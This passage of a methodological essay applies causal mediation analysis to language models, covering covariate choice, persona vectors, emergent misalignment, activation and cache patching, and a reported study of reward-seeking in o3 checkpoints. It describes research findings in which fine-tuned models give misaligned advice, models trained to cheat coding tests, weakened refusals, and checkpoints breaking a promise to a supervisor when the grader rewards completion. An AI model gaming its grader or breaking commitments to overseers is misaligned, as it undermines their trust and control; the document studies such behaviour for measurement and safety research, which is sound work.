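The total gap is 6.0 − 3.6 = 2.4 points. The estimated effect of the shift is 5.1 − 6.2 = −1.1 points. Comparing the shifted runs with the unedited ones would give −0.9 points instead, because shuffling the values itself raised harm by 0.2 points.

If the placebo and the shift lead to different ratings for 5% of the messages, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.7 points, so the invented effect of −1.1 points would be distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 users, the interval would be about ±1.4 points, which is too wide to distinguish that effect from zero. A study of rare harms therefore needs many users, or several answers per message to reduce the random variation.

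The estimate is meaningful only if the two groups' Z values overlap enough, a condition called support. To check this, the experimenter should plot both groups' Z values for each topic. If hardly any exposed users' medication questions have expertise scores as high as the typical unexposed user's, most draws will produce a state that the model seldom reaches with such messages. The experimenter may then need to split the topic or limit the claim to users for whom there is overlap.

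Raters should also check the quality of the answers by recording refusals, incoherent text and missing information in all the runs. A fall in harmful answers from 6.2% to 5.1% is not an improvement if the shift makes the model refuse another 5% of the questions. Van Koevering and Field's steering shows how quickly an edit can ruin the output, and raters may count incoherent text as harmless.

Random draws can also mislead because they ignore everything about a message except W, as the invented caution signal in the section on GPT-2 showed. An alternative is to give each exposed message the value at the same percentile of the unexposed distribution, so that a message at the exposed group's 90th percentile gets the value at the unexposed group's 90th percentile. This gives the exposed group the same distribution as random draws would, but keeps its messages in order. It doesn't need the shuffled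 placebo, because matching percentiles within a message's own group leaves its value unchanged. The result can differ from that of the random draw if the effect of Z depends on the rest of the message.

### How much of the text belongs in the covariates?

The hardest choice is W. In a study of patients, adding covariates usually makes the comparison fairer, and it seems natural to compare users who wrote the same thing. But a fixed network computes Z from the text. If W is the full text, then Z is a function of W, and it has the same value whoever typed the message:

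```
Z = f(W)   →   γ(z | A=0, W) = γ(z | A=1, W)   →   Ψ = 0
```

The difference in the mediator disappears, so the effect in Rytgaard and colleagues' formula is zero by construction. The total gap is also zero, because the model treats identical messages identically. This holds for every model, including one that insults everyone who writes in a certain dialect. With real messages, the comparison usually could not be made, because few messages longer than a greeting occur in both groups and no message occurs with two values of Z, so both support assumptions fail.

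If W is only the topic, the groups can differ in Z for many reasons. Exposed users may have more urgent problems, know less about medicine, use another dialect or give fewer details. The shift removes the part of Z that comes from any of these differences.

The result depends strongly on this choice, as another invented example shows. All the messages are about medication. Z is 1 if the model represents the user as a novice and 0 otherwise, and changing Z from 1 to 0 lowers each message's chance of getting a harmful answer by 10 percentage points.

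| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 50% | 20% |
| Urgent messages with Z = 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Other messages with Z = 1 | 30% | 20% |

Z is 1 for 55% of the exposed users' messages and 28% of the unexposed users'. Matching on topic alone lowers the exposed group's rate from 55% to a target of 28%. If W also includes urgency, the target is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Suppose that also matching on hedges and dialect words raises the target to 51%.

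| Covariates W | Exposed messages with Z = 1 after the shift | Effect on harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 28% | −2.7 |
| Topic and urgency | 40% | −1.5 |
| Topic, urgency, hedges and dialect words | 51% | −0.4 |
| Full text | 55% | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, messages and edit. Each row gives the effect of a different shift, so none is the one true effect that the others estimate with bias.

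In the heart-failure study, W had to remove confounding as well as define which patients were comparable. Here, setting Z removes the confounding, so the experimenter can choose W only to define which messages are comparable. To do this, the experimenter must decide which differences between messages are allowable in Jackson's sense. Urgency is probably allowable, since a model should respond differently to someone who has already taken too many pills. Hedges and dialect words probably are not, and including them in W would remove much of the effect the study is meant to measure.

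It is less clear how to treat real differences in expertise. If exposed users know less about medicine on average, a lower expertise score may be accurate, and some of them may need the simpler answer it produces. Raising the score could then increase harm. The experiment would detect this if the raters judge each answer by what that user could safely do with it.

The covariates don't have to come from the text at all. In the recruitment survey, users could report what they wanted to find out, how urgent it was and what they already knew. These facts influence the message without determining it:

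```
group → need and knowledge → text → Z → answer
group → way of writing     → text → other activations → answer
```

Matching users on need and knowledge leaves differences in how they express the same need, which are closer to what most studies of dialect and style are about. The match is still rough, because two people who both report an urgent question about painkillers may need quite different advice, and users may misjudge what they know. Adding more survey questions improves the match but makes it harder to find an unexposed match for each exposed user.

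### The effect of a shift

The experiment supports the first of the two readings of the IDIE among the exposed, as the effect of shifting the mediator. In the larger invented study, the rate of harmful answers to exposed users would fall by 1.1 points if the model's expertise scores for them had the same distribution as its scores for unexposed users asking about the same topics.

To show that group membership caused 1.1 points of the gap, we would need the messages these users would have written as members of the other group. A rewrite like Van Koevering and Field's can't supply those messages, because GPT-4 changed a few features according to a description of how women and men write. If these users had lived as members of the other group, they might also have asked a different question, or not asked a chatbot at all.

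To support a causal claim about writing, the experimenter could make style the exposure, since people can change how they write. Many people already write differently to a friend and to an employer, so participants could write the same question both ways. Each message would then have a real counterpart from the same author with the same need. Patching Z from one version into the other would give a natural indirect effect of style for each message, without a random draw. The experiment would miss any group difference in what people ask, and participants might change the content as they rewrite.

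## When the exposure is a trait of the model itself

In the studies of users and applicants, the exposure was something about a person, and researchers made comparisons within one model. Developers also ask causal questions about a model's own character, such as how much less harm a malicious or sycophantic model would do if training had not given it that trait. Nobody can undo the training of a finished model, so researchers can't set the trait, just as they couldn't set income in the heart-failure study. They can compare models that have the trait with models that don't, and look for a mediator they can change between the trait and the harm.

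Here A = 1 for a model with the trait and A = 0 for a comparable model without it. Z is an internal representation that differs between them, Y is whether an answer is harmful, and W is the prompt. The main difficulty is finding a comparable model, but once researchers have one, they can run the same prompt through both models, so every exposed run has its own unexposed counterpart and no random draw is necessary.

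### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Like most steering vectors, each is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe how these examples are made in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A model answers questions in character, for example as someone who wants to cause harm, then answers them again under the opposite instruction. Another model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenters discard the answers that fail.

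Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning had moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait. This correlation across trained models doesn't show that the movement changed the models' answers, because the training data may have caused each through a separate mechanism.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found harm that persona vectors did not predict. They fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on false versions of 12 recent facts. They generated the training answers in two ways, by instructing a model to assert the falsehood or by describing a world in which it was true. Both sets of answers lay about equally far along eight persona vectors, yet the answers from instructed falsehoods produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers measured the training texts using the original model's activations,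 so the fine-tuned models' own positions along the vectors may still have differed.

Steering experiments come closer to mediation, but it matters which model is steered. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the share of answers showing the trait from between 4% and 34% to at least 89%. They subtracted the persona vector from the original models, which brought the share below 6%, but those models had much less of the trait to begin with. Estimating the effect among the exposed requires editing the fine-tuned models, and the edit should remove only as much of the vector as fine-tuning added.

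### A persona learned from bad advice

A model fine-tuned on incorrect answers in one narrow field can become harmful in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To study this at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. A copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

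To find the mediator, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

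Wang and colleagues used the strongest edit that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This shows that the feature can control the behaviour, but the size of the edit was unrelated to how far fine-tuning had moved the feature. The size matters because fine-tuning can move the feature without causing any measured harm. In their data, when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, the feature was already clearly more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so reversing that shift could not have reduced the score.

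Their study also has a well-chosen unexposed group. A copy of GPT-4o trained on correct answers to the same questions differs from a misaligned copy only in the quality of its training answers, whereas the original GPT-4o also differs in having had no fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) likewise includes a model trained on benign medical advice alongside three trained on harmful advice.

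The choice of comparison model can reverse a result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on insecure code, and other copies on the same code presented as teaching material. The original model gave no misaligned answers, the copies trained on insecure code gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the copies trained on the educational version gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The malicious data therefore appears to increase misalignment when the comparison is the original model, but not when it is the educational copies.

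### Patching one model into another

Copying activations between two versions of a model can show how much of a repair's effect went through Z, and the same method works for a trait. The experimenter gives the fine-tuned model the base model's Z and measures the change in harm. This is the one-sided shift applied to models. Even replacing a layer's entire state can be informative here, unlike in the GPT-2 experiments, because fine-tuning may have changed the later layers too.

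Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. Their mediator is the cache, the numbers that a model stores about earlier tokens and looks up when it writes the next one. They fine-tuned each model on 12 tasks, including giving bad medical advice, and swapped caches between the fine-tuned and base versions.

After training on the medical advice, one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, against 0.0% for its base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. The effect among the exposed depends on the reverse swap, where the fine-tuned model uses the base model's cache. That swap removed most of the misalignment and similar dispositions. Learned abilities, such as turning text into structured records, depended mostly on the weights rather than the cache.

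Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the last token of the prompt. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes a disposition into tokens that are the same in every training example. They used a light form of fine-tuning, and when they trained the models harder or updated all the weights, the models seemed to depend less on the cache. The share of the effect that runs through the cache therefore depends partly on the training method.

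### Had the model been trained otherwise

Suppose patching removes most of a model's misalignment. It is tempting to conclude that the model would have been harmless if it had never acquired the representation, but that is a claim about training. At least three comparisons are easy to confuse:

```
finished model  vs  finished model with the base model's Z
finished model  vs  model trained on different data
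finished model  vs  model trained on the same data with Z held back
```

The first corresponds to the first reading of the IDIE among the exposed, in which it is the effect of shifting the mediator. The other two require new training runs, and their results can be very different.

Nadaf's experiments show how different the results can be when a subspace is removed throughout fine-tuning rather than afterward. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small subspace of the model's activations that separates reckless from cautious speakers. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of that misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), but removing it throughout fine-tuning eliminated all of it. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension did almost nothing in either case.

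One explanation is that fine-tuning builds several routes to the behaviour when the subspace is available, and a late edit blocks only one of them. But the model trained without the subspace also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so perhaps it avoided misalignment because it barely learned from the data. Nadaf also set the subspace to zero instead of to the base model's values, so the 36% is only a rough estimate of the effect of a matched shift.

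"Trained without acquiring the persona" is ambiguous, because there are several ways to stop a model from acquiring a persona during training. The table lists four, with the percentages of misaligned answers. The models and test questions differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Change during fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace from the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |
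| Stop the weights from changing along that subspace | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Push the activations away from a persona direction | 24% | 51% |
| Penalize harmful shifts in 20 features | 40% | 2.8% |

The first two rows are from Nadaf. The third is from an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf cites, which had one training run per condition. They attribute the result to the optimizer compensating for the push. An intervention on training therefore fails the requirement that different ways of setting Z have the same effect.

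The last row comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026). They fine-tuned a Llama model on bad financial advice and added a penalty whenever one of the features moved from its base-model value in the harmful direction. At the penalty strength shown in the table, 12% of answers were also incoherent, but a weaker penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six other fields with little loss of quality.

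When they trained for longer, the misalignment came back despite the penalty. They found new features in the same layer that could control it. Replacing that layer's state with the base model's for each generated token removed the misalignment again, so it still depended on that layer, but the 20 blocked features no longer accounted for it. No patching experiment on the first model could have predicted this, because it depends on what the optimizer does after someone blocks the original features.

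Suppressing a trait can also change other behaviour. Tang and colleagues tried what Chen's group calls preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during fine-tuning, to limit how much of the trait the weights encode, and removes it afterwards. With the hallucination vector at full strength, all three models still hallucinated in at least 70% of answers. Yet in the smaller Qwen model, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content fell from 72% to 4%. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have counteracted that. Whatever the reason, the steered and unsteered models differ in more than how often they hallucinate.

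If the harmful data are known and the fine-tuning was short, it is better to retrain the model without those data than to analyze a mediator. Wang and colleagues did this when they replaced incorrect answers with correct ones. Retraining lets the experimenter set the exposure, so the difference between the models trained with and without the harmful data is the effect of those data, whichever representations it runs through.

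Correcting a misaligned model afterwards is a different experiment, because the corrected model may not be equivalent to one that never saw the bad data. Wang and colleagues took a copy that had learned to write insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four examples per step. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the copy corrected with health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code.

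### Changing a belief to reveal a trait

Retraining is much less practical when the exposure is a long training run at a leading laboratory. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards, and these two traits are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second trait reward-seeking.

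They studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

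| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The documents must describe the preferences of both the grader and the users, because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues also ran a larger test on four checkpoints, using harmless choices of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, the preference for one side over the other changed little during training, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

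The experiment sets a belief, and the trait is how strongly behaviour responds to it:

```
reward-seeking = Y(grader rewards completion) − Y(grader rewards honesty)
```

Reversing the beliefs in the late checkpoint changes its rate of promise-breaking by 78 points. This does not mean the rate would fall by 78 points if the checkpoint did not seek reward. A model that had simply formed a habit of finishing tasks might break the promise 87% of the time under both beliefs. It would score zero on reward-seeking but be no more honest than the checkpoint.

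The rise from 16 to 78 also cannot be attributed to the trait alone, because the late checkpoint has had more of every kind of training in the run. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that reinforcement learning strengthens traits correlated with reward, so other traits may have grown along with this one. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations and found none adequate, but they had only one training run. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning on the documents may change more than the intended beliefs. In the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

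Another test set the exposure directly, using two open models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over the three rival authorities, the preference for the grader's coding style was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. This is good evidence that training a model to exploit its grader can increase reward-seeking, though the size of the increase differed greatly between the two models.

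A mediation analysis of the o3 study would need Z to be a representation of the grader. Højmark and colleagues mention that Anthropic found such a representation in Claude Fable 5, and that steering against it changed the model's behaviour. With two o3 checkpoints, an experimenter could set the representation in the late checkpoint to its values in the early one and count broken promises. This would estimate how much the representation contributes to the late checkpoint's dishonesty, without any claim about how o3 would have turned out after different training.

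### Models with no common ancestor

All these comparisons use versions of one model. A sycophantic Llama and a less sycophantic Qwen, for example, can't be compared this way because their activations have no shared axes. Swapping two neurons in a network, together with all their connections, reorders the list of activations but leaves every output the same. Training from a different random start can produce differences of this kind throughout the network, so the 500th number in Llama's activations has no particular relation to the 500th in Qwen's.

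Researchers can learn a translation between two models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken expressed Llama's sycophancy vector in the shared features and rebuilt it in Qwen, where it produced very similar sycophantic answers.

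Translating a direction from one model to another is easier than translating a value along it. Suppose we fit a linear map with a constant term from Llama's activations to Qwen's by minimizing the squared error. On the texts used for fitting, the average translated activation equals Qwen's average exactly. If Llama was further along the sycophancy direction on those texts, the map removes the difference we wanted to measure.

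Some features may have no counterpart in the other model, in which case the unexposed model has no value of Z to copy. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama that they could not match in Qwen. They modified the standard crosscoder because it tends to treat features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also suggests that the standard method overestimates what two separately trained models have in common.

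Checkpoints of one model are easier to compare, but they aren't always directly comparable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model, after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished chat model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and the size of the activations had changed so much that the researchers had to rescale their edits. Copying raw values is safest between versions separated by a short fine-tuning run, as in the studies by Wang and by Loos and Eberle.

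Even with a perfect translation, different model families would make a poor comparison group, because families such as Llama and Qwen differ in data, size, architecture and later training. Sorting 20 models by four such characteristics with three levels each would give 81 combinations, and hardly any would contain both an exposed and an unexposed model. The medical studies had the same support problem, but they had thousands of units rather than 20.

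Testing each model on more prompts does not make up for having few training runs. Suppose that three models trained on bad data give harmful answers at rates of 4%, 10% and 16%, and three trained on good data do so at rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. The average difference is 8 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts per model, each rate is accurate to within a point, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the data across training runs is about −6 to +22 points. A claim about what a kind of training does therefore needs many training runs, although thousands of prompts can establish what an edit does to one particular model.

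Developers can collect them more easily than outsiders. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 post-training runs and uses how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much reward it earned to predict the gains from reinforcement learning. With that many runs, a developer could assign the suspect data to runs at random, fine-tune each from the same checkpoint, and record both the representation and the harm.
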